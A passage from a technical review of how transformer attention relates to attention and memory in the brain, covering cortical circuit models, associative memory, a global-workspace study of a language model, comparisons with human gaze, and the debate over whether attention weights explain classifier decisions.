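The circuit needs a small column of neurons for every pair of tokens. Granier and Senn apply this to the area of mouse cortex that processes whisker touch, which has 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small ones of around 100 neurons. That would make one head of about 100,000 neurons that compares 33 tokens with each other, and the whole mouse cortex could hold about 100 such heads. But the number of small columns grows with the square of the number of tokens. At 100 neurons per column, one head for 1,000 tokens would need 100 million neurons, about ten times as many as the mouse cortex contains.

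Granier and Senn use a form of linear attention instead of softmax, which they say "appears hard to implement neuronally". The circuit passes the queries and keys through a function that makes every entry positive, takes their dot product, and divides it by the pooled activity of the cells near the surface. This is divisive normalization without the added constant, so the weights still sum to one, as they do in the transformer but not in Reynolds and Heeger's brain model. The stored matrix of linear attention also offers a way to avoid the quadratic growth.

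Existing measurements fit parts of the proposal. Input to the upper branches of deep pyramidal cells multiplies their firing, and silencing the cells near the surface changes the gain of the deep ones. Granier and Senn also cite an experiment in which inactivating feedback between cortical areas showed that this feedback contributes to attentional gain. These results make the circuit plausible, but many other computations could use the same multiplications. The proposal leaves out the transformer's MLPs and residual stream, and does not settle how the cortex would keep earlier items in a sequence available or learn the right connections. Granier and Senn say they do not claim that the brain implements transformers.

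### Attention as memory retrieval

Another line of research suggests that the transformer's attention operation is more like memory in the brain than attention in the brain. An associative memory stores patterns and retrieves the one that best matches a cue, as when a person recognises a familiar face in poor light. Hopfield networks are a classic example. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and his colleagues showed that the update rule of a modern, continuous version of the Hopfield network is the attention formula, with the stored patterns as the keys and values and the cue as the query.

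Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found a similar link between attention and a model that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. In Kanerva's model, every neuron has a fixed address, a long string of zeros and ones. Each memory also has an address, and the model stores a copy of the memory's content in every neuron whose address differs from the memory's in at most d places. To retrieve something, the model averages the contents of every neuron whose address differs from the query in at most d places.

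Memories close to the query count for more because more of the neurons being read hold copies of them. If one memory has copies in 60 of those neurons and another in 20, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The number of these copies falls roughly exponentially as a memory's address gets further from the query, so dividing each memory's count by the total gives approximately the softmax weights, without any neuron computing an exponential.

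The approximation requires queries and keys of a standard length and a suitable value of β, the factor that multiplies the scores before softmax. A larger β concentrates the weight on the closest matches. Bricken and Pehlevan examined translation models that learn β in training and found values between 10 and 25. Those values lie among the settings that suit Kanerva's memory for different purposes, such as tolerating noisy cues or storing as many patterns as possible. Estimates for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, mostly agreed. This is only a loose test, because they calculated the ideal settings for random patterns, and the patterns a transformer stores are far from random.

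The cerebellum could also plausibly implement Kanerva's model. Its very numerous granule cells could act as the neurons with fixed addresses, and its Purkinje cells could add up what those neurons hold. The match is incomplete, and doesn't explain, for example, how Purkinje cells store the time intervals associated with memories. But if the cerebellum works this way, the brain's nearest equivalent of a transformer's attention lies outside both the dorsal and the ventral attention networks.

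In several respects, attention heads do retrieval. Attention in the brain mostly changes how the brain processes something that is present now. A transformer's attention head uses a cue to find relevant earlier tokens, which remain available as keys and values. When Zeng and colleagues gave a model "mango=wood" in a list and later asked about "mango", the task was much like a test in which people memorise pairs of words. Gros makes a related comparison between working memory and the context window, the text a model can process at once.

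This match is also imperfect. A Hopfield network can repeat its update until it settles on one stored pattern, while an attention head updates once and often returns a blend of patterns. The head's keys and values also last only as long as the context. Bricken and Pehlevan look for longer-lasting memories in the MLPs, citing evidence that these layers store fixed pairs of keys and values learned in training.

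Retrieval and attention also partly overlap in the brain. Lindsay cites imaging evidence that the parietal regions that direct attention may play similar roles in memory retrieval. In some experiments, people also recall words less well while doing another demanding task. The retrieval account therefore better describes a single attention head, but it leaves open whether anything in the whole model resembles the brain's limited capacity.

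### A workspace with limited capacity

Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared workspace from which all of them can read. The workspace holds little, so information has to compete for a place in it, and attention influences what gets in. Drawing on this theory, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

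The Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the words the model produces at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction in the residual stream for every token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the "soccer" direction means that the model is ready to produce "soccer" in a suitable context, even if it never does. They use the term J-space for what small combinations of these directions can represent.

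In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The number of separate ideas was smaller. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared among the top 25 readings at any comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category rather than remembering 80 words separately.

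People can typically hold three or four items in working memory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) makes this comparison and argues that the figure of 25 is probably inflated, because several words can describe one object or scene. The figure of six is closer to the human number, but it depends on the lens and on counting a word as present when it ranks in the top 25. Gurnee and colleagues found that their main conclusions held with other thresholds. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-token name.

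The contents appear to compete. After eight animals, a single colour word made colours dominate the readings and pushed out most of the animals. Words from one category otherwise stayed long after the model had read them, so the new category displaced the animals, rather than the passage of time. This is the closest thing in these results to the reset that some researchers attribute to the ventral network, although Gurnee and colleagues did not identify a separate part of the model that triggers it. The model could also hold two ideas at the same token when told to think about both, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another idea. Dehaene and Naccache describe that difficulty as moderate.

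Instructions influence what enters the workspace. When the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the readings in several layers, although neither the sentence nor the output mentioned it. Telling the model to ignore a topic produced weaker readings than telling it to think about the topic, but stronger ones than not mentioning it. A question placed before a passage had a similar effect. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the readings as it read. When it was asked only for the next word, "past" did not appear, though it still chose a word in the right tense. These results are some of the best evidence that a language model can select information according to a goal.

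Attention heads help to maintain these contents. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that strongly and accurately copy J-space directions from one token to another, and switched off the top 1% in the middle layers. They tested the model by adding an idea to its activity while it read the user's message and asking whether it detected one. Switching off these heads reduced how often the model named the idea from 54% to 9%, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore seem to matter much more for sharing information that the model can report than for routine prediction.

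Workspace theory also predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-none process called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by feeding the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for such a test, think the result points to limited capacity but consider full ignition still unproven. In the brain, loops between areas sustain the activity, while a transformer's layers run once in a fixed order. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the succession of layers might partly substitute for those loops, as might feeding each word the model writes back into its input.

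These findings need independent replication, partly because Anthropic studied its own model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the invited comments as independent perspectives, but Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study, and they say the report changed partly in response to their questions.

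The workspace doesn't make softmax attention a scarce resource either. When an animal drops out of the J-space readings, its keys and values remain in the model's cache, and a later head can still retrieve them if a question is about that animal. A person who loses a word from working memory has to recall it from longer-term memory or see the list again. The capacity limit that Gurnee and colleagues measured therefore applies to how much the model has ready to use at one position, and the model can use attention to retrieve the rest.

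## Do models attend as people do?

A transformer might give most weight to the parts of a picture that people look at, even if it computes attention differently from a brain. To test this, researchers turn the model's attention weights into a map of the picture and compare it with a map of where people looked. The results depend heavily on how they make the model's map and on what else they compare with the human data.

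### Early comparisons

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. To map human attention without eye tracking, they gave online workers a blurred picture, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen as few areas as possible while keeping the question answerable. Workers sharpened the player and the racket when the question was which game people were playing, and the floor when it was about the surface. Other people who saw only the partly sharpened pictures answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original pictures, so the human maps left out little of the information needed to answer.

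The models used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and added an attention step that depended on the question. Das and colleagues ranked the cells of a 14-by-14 grid in each map from most to least attended and correlated the rankings. Maps from different people correlated at 0.62 on average, but the models' maps correlated with people's at about 0.25. Maps from a saliency model, which predicts where people look when they have no question to answer, correlated with people's at 0.50.

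Most of the saliency model's advantage came from centre bias. Interesting things tend to be near the middle of photographs, and people tend to look there. The saliency maps correlated at 0.88 with a map that highlighted only the centre. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, the saliency model's score fell to −0.06 and the best attention model's to 0.11. The attention maps therefore captured a little about the question that the saliency model missed.

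Attention weights are also only one way to map what a model uses. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, compared trained attention modules with methods applied to a network after training. One of these methods, guided backpropagation, works backwards from the output to estimate how sensitive it is to each pixel. For each of 25 images, they used six measures of human visual selectivity, including eye fixations, ratings of how recognisable small patches were, and people's ability to notice that a dot had moved. They then extracted the component that the six measures shared.

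The best match with that component, a correlation of 0.71, came from a version of guided backpropagation applied to AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network. The attention modules, which learn to mask parts of the image or of the network's later activity, matched people significantly less well. The type of mapping method accounted for 36% of the variation in how well the maps matched people, and the network's architecture for 25%. An apparent match between a network and people can therefore depend as much on the mapping method as on the network.

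Langlois and colleagues also checked whether the maps picked out useful regions. People found it easier to classify images quickly when the images were masked according to the networks' maps than when control masks were used. However, the attention modules in the study belonged to convolutional networks, so the results don't show how well a transformer's attention weights match human gaze.

### Four captioning models

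*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with older designs by training four models to caption pictures. In each model, an encoder turns the picture into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. A decoder then writes the caption one word at a time while attending to those vectors. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), which treats patches of the picture as tokens. The decoder was either a transformer with cross-attention or an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with the additive attention first used for translation. All four learned from the same captions with the same training settings.

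An eye tracker recorded 49 participants as they looked at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the Describe task, 22 participants described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

| Encoder and decoder | Match with gaze, Social | Match with gaze, Describe | Cells attended, out of 196 | Correlation between maps for the two tasks |
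|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 195 | 0.745 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 195 | 0.767 |
| CNN and transformer | 74% | 60% | 91–118 | 0.344 |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 47% | 121–148 | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18 (Social), 26 (Describe) | 0.658 |

With either encoder, the LSTM decoder matched human gaze better than the transformer decoder did. The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variation in the match, and the choice of encoder for 9%.

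### The human ceiling

The percentages are relative to how well people match each other. Christian and colleagues correlated each participant's map with every other participant's map of the same photograph and set the average, 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task, to 100%. A score of 89% therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.24 for Social or 0.22 for Describe. The averages between people are low because people doing the same task still look at different things, and each person fixates only a few places in a photograph. They aren't comparable with the 0.62 that Das and colleagues found, because participants in that study knew the answer and deliberately chose which areas to sharpen.

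A model could also, in principle, exceed 100%. Suppose each person's map combines a pattern everyone shares with individual variation, and any two people's maps correlate at 0.25. A map of the shared pattern alone would correlate with each person's map at 0.5, the square root of 0.25, because only one of the two maps would contain individual variation. A perfect model of the shared pattern would then score about 200%. A model that reaches 89% may therefore still miss a lot of what is predictable about human gaze.

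### Sharpness, tasks and the choice of head

The LSTM maps scored well even though they were almost flat. The LSTM decoders spread their attention over the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 cells, by a measure based on entropy, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 or 26. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between cells, so a nearly flat map can score as well as a sharply peaked one. The transformers' maps were sharper than the LSTMs' but much more diffuse than people's. Christian and colleagues averaged each model's weights over all the words in the caption, so attention during a single word may have been more concentrated.

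The transformers' maps also changed more between the two tasks than the LSTMs' did. Christian and colleagues count this as a resemblance to people, whose gaze also shifts with the task. But by their figures, the LSTMs are closer to people. The maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 for the LSTMs, 0.66 for people and only about 0.35 for the transformers. The researchers also compared each model's maps before and after further training on social captions, whereas a person can switch tasks on hearing a new instruction. The change is therefore weak evidence of anything like endogenous attention.

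A transformer decoder in this study has four layers of eight heads, so it produces 32 maps for every image. Christian and colleagues reported the score of the single head that best matched human gaze. To avoid inflating that score, they chose the head using four-fifths of the images and scored it on the remaining fifth, doing this five times with a different fifth held out each time. The same head matched best every time. The score is therefore reliable for that head, but it doesn't represent the decoder as a whole. Choosing the best of 32 maps gives the transformers an advantage over the LSTMs, which have only one, but the transformers still scored lower.

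### Comparisons with simpler maps

Two maps that did not come from any captioning model scored higher than all four models in at least one task. The first was the average of where participants had looked in the other 199 photographs. It reached 94% in the Describe task, even though it contains no information about the photograph it is predicting. The second marked the outlines of the people in the photograph and reached 98% in the Social task.

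Christian and colleagues then corrected for centre bias in both the models' scores and the human ceiling. The score of the best model, the CNN with an LSTM, fell from 89% in both tasks to 68% in the Social task and 54% in the Describe task. All four models still predicted something specific to each picture. The LSTM decoders still scored higher than the transformers with the same encoder, though one of the four differences was no longer significant.

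Transformer decoders may not be generally worse at this. Christian and colleagues also tested Molmo 7B-D, a much larger vision-language model with 784 attention heads. Its best head scored 86% in the Social task and 94% in the Describe task, about the same as their best model. After the correction for centre bias, Molmo scored 78% and 89%, higher than all four. Another large model, Qwen3.5 9B, did much less well. Only 8 of its layers use full attention, so there were fewer maps to choose from.

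Christian and colleagues name two limits of their comparison. Their transformer decoders had more layers and parameters than the LSTMs, so the difference might come from size or depth instead of the attention mechanism. People also explore a new picture with one eye movement after another, while a model processes all 196 cells at once. A diffuse map may score well only because it covers places people looked at while exploring.

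A model's training, as well as its architecture, affects how closely its attention matches people's. Christian and colleagues cite Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), who found that attention in vision transformers resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, in which a model learns from pictures without labels. The same architecture did not show this resemblance when it was trained to classify labelled pictures. More accurate models don't always match people better. Of the two models that Das and colleagues tested, the more accurate one matched people slightly better. But Fel and colleagues (2022), whom Christian's team also cites, found that as image models became more accurate, they became less like people in which parts of a picture affected their output.

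### Predicting brain activity

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' maps with fMRI data from eight people who had each seen about 1,000 pictures. For each point in the brain areas they studied, they used the 196 weights in a model's map to predict the response to a picture. For all four models, the predictions were worst in parietal cortex, where the researchers had expected them to be best because of its proposed role as a priority map. The predictions were better in early visual cortex and in the ventral and lateral areas that respond to objects, faces and bodies.

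They suggest that the scanning task may be responsible. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre and reported whether they had seen each picture before, so they had less reason to shift attention than someone writing a caption. Another possibility is that the maps mostly reflect where things are in the picture. Visual areas respond to that with or without attention, so a map could predict their activity without resembling the brain's attention.

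Some other results fit this second explanation. A simple map of the edges in each picture predicted activity in early visual cortex better than the trained models did, although the models were better elsewhere. The encoder, which determines what information about the picture is available, affected how well the maps predicted brain activity. The type of decoder made no overall difference to these predictions, even though it had mattered most for predicting gaze.

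### Resemblance and faithfulness

A close match shows that a model's map is useful for predicting where people look, but it is not evidence that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the model's output. For example, the average of the other 199 photographs matched people well, though it does not describe how any model works.

Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark that appeared on most of the horse pictures in its training data. A map that highlighted the horse would look sensible to people but would be wrong about the model, because an accurate map would highlight the watermark. A poor match with human gaze is therefore no evidence against a map either, since the model may use parts of the picture that people ignore.

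Choosing a head because it resembles human gaze doesn't help, because this procedure never tests whether the head affects the caption.

### The grouping argument

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, raise a more basic objection to the comparison. They argue that a vision transformer's attention operation performs what psychologists call perceptual grouping, in which people see similar or neighbouring elements as belonging together. They interpret the dot product between queries and keys as a measure of how similar two patches are. On this interpretation, each patch takes in the most information from the patches most like it, so similar patches become more alike.

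An invented example with three patches shows the effect. Their vectors are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). Each vector also serves as its patch's query, key and value, and the scores are not scaled. The attention outputs are about (1.98, 0.51), (1.93, 0.78) and (0.27, 1.85). The outputs of the two similar patches are only about a quarter as far apart as their original vectors, while the third remains distant from both. A real model adds these outputs to the existing vectors and repeats the process in every layer. Mehrani and Tsotsos compare this to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique that adjusts the interpretation of each part of an image to fit the parts around it.

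The example works neatly because its queries and keys are identical. In a trained transformer they differ, so a head can learn to match things that are not alike, such as "in" and "keep" in the earlier example. The value matrix can also change what a patch receives, so attending to another patch doesn't necessarily make the two more similar. The formula therefore allows grouping but doesn't require it, and only experiments can show how much grouping trained models do.

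Mehrani and Tsotsos tested five families of vision transformers on pictures with four rows of shapes, in which alternate rows differed in one property, such as colour or size. They measured the output of the attention step, not the attention weights. If A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs for the two groups of shapes in one channel, meaning one entry of the output vectors, their grouping index is

GI = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

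The index is 0 when the channel responds equally to both groups and 1 when it responds to only one. In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every property, and above 0.6 for colour in the first layer. The models therefore distinguish the groups. But the index is weak evidence that attention does the grouping, because a single filter that responds to red would also score above zero when one group is red and the other is green, with no attention involved.

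Mehrani and Tsotsos's second argument is that information in these models flows only forwards, from the picture to the output, so goals cannot influence what the models attend to. At most, the models could have exogenous attention. To test for this, Mehrani and Tsotsos used pictures in which one item differed from the rest, such as a tilted bar among upright ones. People notice such an item almost immediately. They turned the output of each attention step into a saliency map and checked whether its highest point fell on the odd item. If it didn't, they masked that point and moved on to the next highest, counting the steps it took to find the item.

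The models generally gave more salience to the background or to the ordinary items than to the odd one. When the odd item differed in colour, size or orientation, a standard vision transformer found it most often with maps from its earlier layers. This would be expected of a process that favours similarity, because an odd item has nothing similar to group with. However, the models had learned to classify pictures, and finding the odd item may not have helped with that.

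These results are good evidence that such models lack human-like exogenous attention, but the claim about goals doesn't apply to all transformers. In a captioning model, the words written so far affect which parts of the picture the decoder attends to, and in a language model, instructions in the prompt can redirect attention.

The contrast between grouping and attention is also less sharp in people than the paper's title implies. Researchers have proposed that people group the parts of a scene into objects by spreading attention from one part to the next. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) models this process by spreading attention between patches that a vision transformer represents in similar ways. On this view, a similarity signal like the one Mehrani and Tsotsos describe could be part of how attention works,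 although something else would have to determine where the spreading starts.

### A transformer with memory

In *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) accept much of this criticism. They agree that transformers can show human-like patterns in text, citing Zou and colleagues (2023) on people who read with a goal in mind. But they argue that vision transformers mostly group low-level features and are not guided by goals. They therefore built a small vision transformer with a memory that feeds back into its attention, and trained it on a version of the Posner cueing task.

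Each trial has seven steps. A cue appears at one of two places on the screen, followed by a blank screen and then four striped patches. On half of the trials, one patch changes its tilt at the sixth step. The cue also shows the chance (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) that any change will happen at the cued place. At each step the model either waits or reports a change, and it receives a reward only for a correct decision.

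The model divides the screen into four parts and keeps a separate memory for each. It computes one set of queries, keys and values from what is on the screen and another from memory, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. A remembered cue can therefore direct attention even when the screen is blank.

After training, the model detected a 10-degree change about half the time at a place with a fully reliable cue, but only about 15% of the time at an uncued place. The difference mostly disappeared with the 25% cue, which is uninformative when there are four possible places. The model also responded faster to changes at the cued place.

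Its attention weights changed over the trial much as attention does in monkeys. They moved to the cued place when the cue appeared and stayed there during the blank screen. When the patches appeared, the weights became nearly even, then shifted back towards the cued place shortly before a change was due. A large change elsewhere could still draw the weights to it, though less easily when the cue was reliable.

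Morgan and colleagues then intervened in the model, much as other researchers had stimulated the frontal eye fields and superior colliculus in monkeys. They forced a high attention weight onto one place and measured how often and how quickly the model reported a change. Forcing the weight at the moment of the change altered both measures, but forcing it when the cue appeared had little effect, as experimenters also found when they stimulated the superior colliculus. So in this model, the attention weights at the moment of the change are a cause of behaviour. The intervention affected both the model's sensitivity to changes and its bias towards reporting them, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that the search for separate brain areas behind these two effects may be misguided.

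The comparison with monkeys is qualitative, and the model is tiny. It attends to only four places, which the designers lined up with the four striped patches, and information can pass between those places only through attention before the model makes its decision. Changing the attention weights is more likely to matter here than in a model with dozens of layers and many heads.

Even this result depended on details of the model's design and training. The cueing effect and the effect of changing the weights were both weak when Morgan and colleagues fed the memory in as extra tokens, the design closest to how a standard transformer handles earlier context. Adding the memory signal instead of multiplying by it gave intermediate results. They also trained two versions on correct answers instead of rewards. Both learned the task reasonably well, but the cue's reliability did not affect how well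 they detected changes, and forcing their attention weights onto one place made almost no difference to their behaviour.

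## The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers who study text classifiers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Many of them had been publishing heat maps that highlighted the words with the largest attention weights, to show why a classifier made its decision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that these maps mostly don't show that. About six months later, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments had not settled the question. The two sides disagreed partly about the experiments and partly about what counts as an explanation.

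### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To show the danger of confusing them, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge would then base a legal decision on a false belief about the model.

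People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because if they already knew how the model worked they wouldn't need an explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model used.

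Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, which identify the inputs responsible for an output. They held that if attention provides such explanations, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the second requirement, writing that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They pointed out that some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision, so several accounts can coexist and people have to judge them. But they conceded that the requirement makes sense for anyone who wants to know how a model's inputs led to its output.

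### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace mainly studied classifiers with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The LSTM produces one vector per word, the attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so it has one heat map.

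They compared the weights with two common measures of importance. The gradient measure estimates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the attention weights and the importance measure rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

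The table gives the average τ for four of their datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews. The 20 Newsgroups task is to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, and the Diabetes task is to tell from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. A range means the two classes had different averages.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
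|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |

A τ of 0.44 means that the two measures rank 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last column shows models without a recurrent network, in which each word's vector depends only on that word. Agreement was much higher in these models, so much of the mismatch probably arises because the LSTM mixes information between words before it reaches the attention layer.

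These correlations are hard to interpret. Jain and Wallace said that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores provide the ground truth about a model, and that nobody knows how high the correlation should be. In a long review, most of the word pairs that τ compares consist of two words that hardly matter, so τ could be low even if both measures ranked the same few important words highest. However, the gradient and leave-one-out measures correlated more strongly with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

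Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument convincing, but later evidence weakened it. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. If the other methods also disagree with each other, attention's disagreement with two of them is weak evidence against attention in particular.

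### The search for alternative weights

In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained model alone. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged.

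They measured the change in output with total variation distance (TVD). With two classes, TVD is the change in the predicted probability, and the search allowed a change of at most 0.01. For question-answering tasks, the limit was 0.05. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the weights are identical and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For a two-word text with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives a JSD of 0.37.

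For many texts, the search found weights that were close to the maximum distance from the original weights but barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the alternative weights highlighted "was". With either set of weights, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

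The main exception was the Diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and the search could not move the weights far without changing the prediction much. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these records are such strong evidence that the prediction changes sharply if the model attends elsewhere.

A simplified example shows why alternative weights are easy to find. In a two-class model, the final layer in effect gives each word's vector a score, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the scores. Suppose "waste" and "was" both score −5, because the LSTM has passed information from one to the other, and a third word scores 0. If their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the average is −4.75, which gives a probability of about 0.01. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "was" leaves the average,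 and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

The weights can vary even when the scores don't match. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, which must sum to one and give the right average. These two conditions leave 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that attention weights should have been more likely to pass. It checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings in reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and ran the final layer again.

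Serrano and Smith began by removing one vector at a time. In a model that attended to whole sentences, removing the most attended sentence of a Yahoo question changed the predicted topic in about 9% of cases, while removing a random sentence changed it in about 2%. The largest weight therefore carries some information about importance. But in about 90% of cases neither removal changed the predicted topic, even though the questions averaged only about six sentences. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

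Because some vectors may be redundant, one test removes them one after another until the model's decision changes. If attention ranks importance well, removing the most attended vectors first should change the decision after only a few removals. The test compares this order with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which estimates how the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight.

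Removing vectors in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but ranking them by gradient often worked better still. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates something close to what the test measures. Even so, the result means that the size of a weight can be a poor guide to its effect on the decision.

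The fraction of words Serrano and Smith had to remove before the decision changed depended heavily on the part of the model before the attention layer. It was often large with a recurrent network that read the whole text, much smaller with a convolutional network that combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and smaller still when nothing mixed the words beforehand. In that last case, attention also ranked importance about as well as the gradient did, or better. Attention is a better guide to the importance of words when each vector represents a single word, which agrees with the last column of Jain and Wallace's results.

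### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as if they were separate from the model. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace found the altered weights by running a separate search for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM classifier as Jain and Wallace and several of the same datasets.

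The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The simple network in the last three columns processes each word without its context.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
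|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

In the test with uniform weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model to give every word in a text the same weight. This clearly hurt performance on Diabetes but made little difference on SST and almost none on the two news datasets, one of which was 20 Newsgroups. If a model does about as well without learning attention weights, it is unsurprising that changing them has little effect, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets. Jain and Wallace had found some of their weakest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, which means part of their evidence came from a task that hardly needed attention.

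Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary anyway. The weights were similar across models on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This variation makes it less impressive that a search could find very different weights for these patients, and it also suggests that their original weights were partly arbitrary.

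The third test used the LSTM's attention weights, frozen, in the simple network. The network did better with them than with uniform weights or weights it learned for itself. The LSTM's weights therefore tend to mark words that help with the task even in a different model, which would be unlikely if the weights were arbitrary.

The last test was the most direct answer to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model, the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. For each text, training minimised

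TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. KL is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the adversary's weights differ from the original model's.

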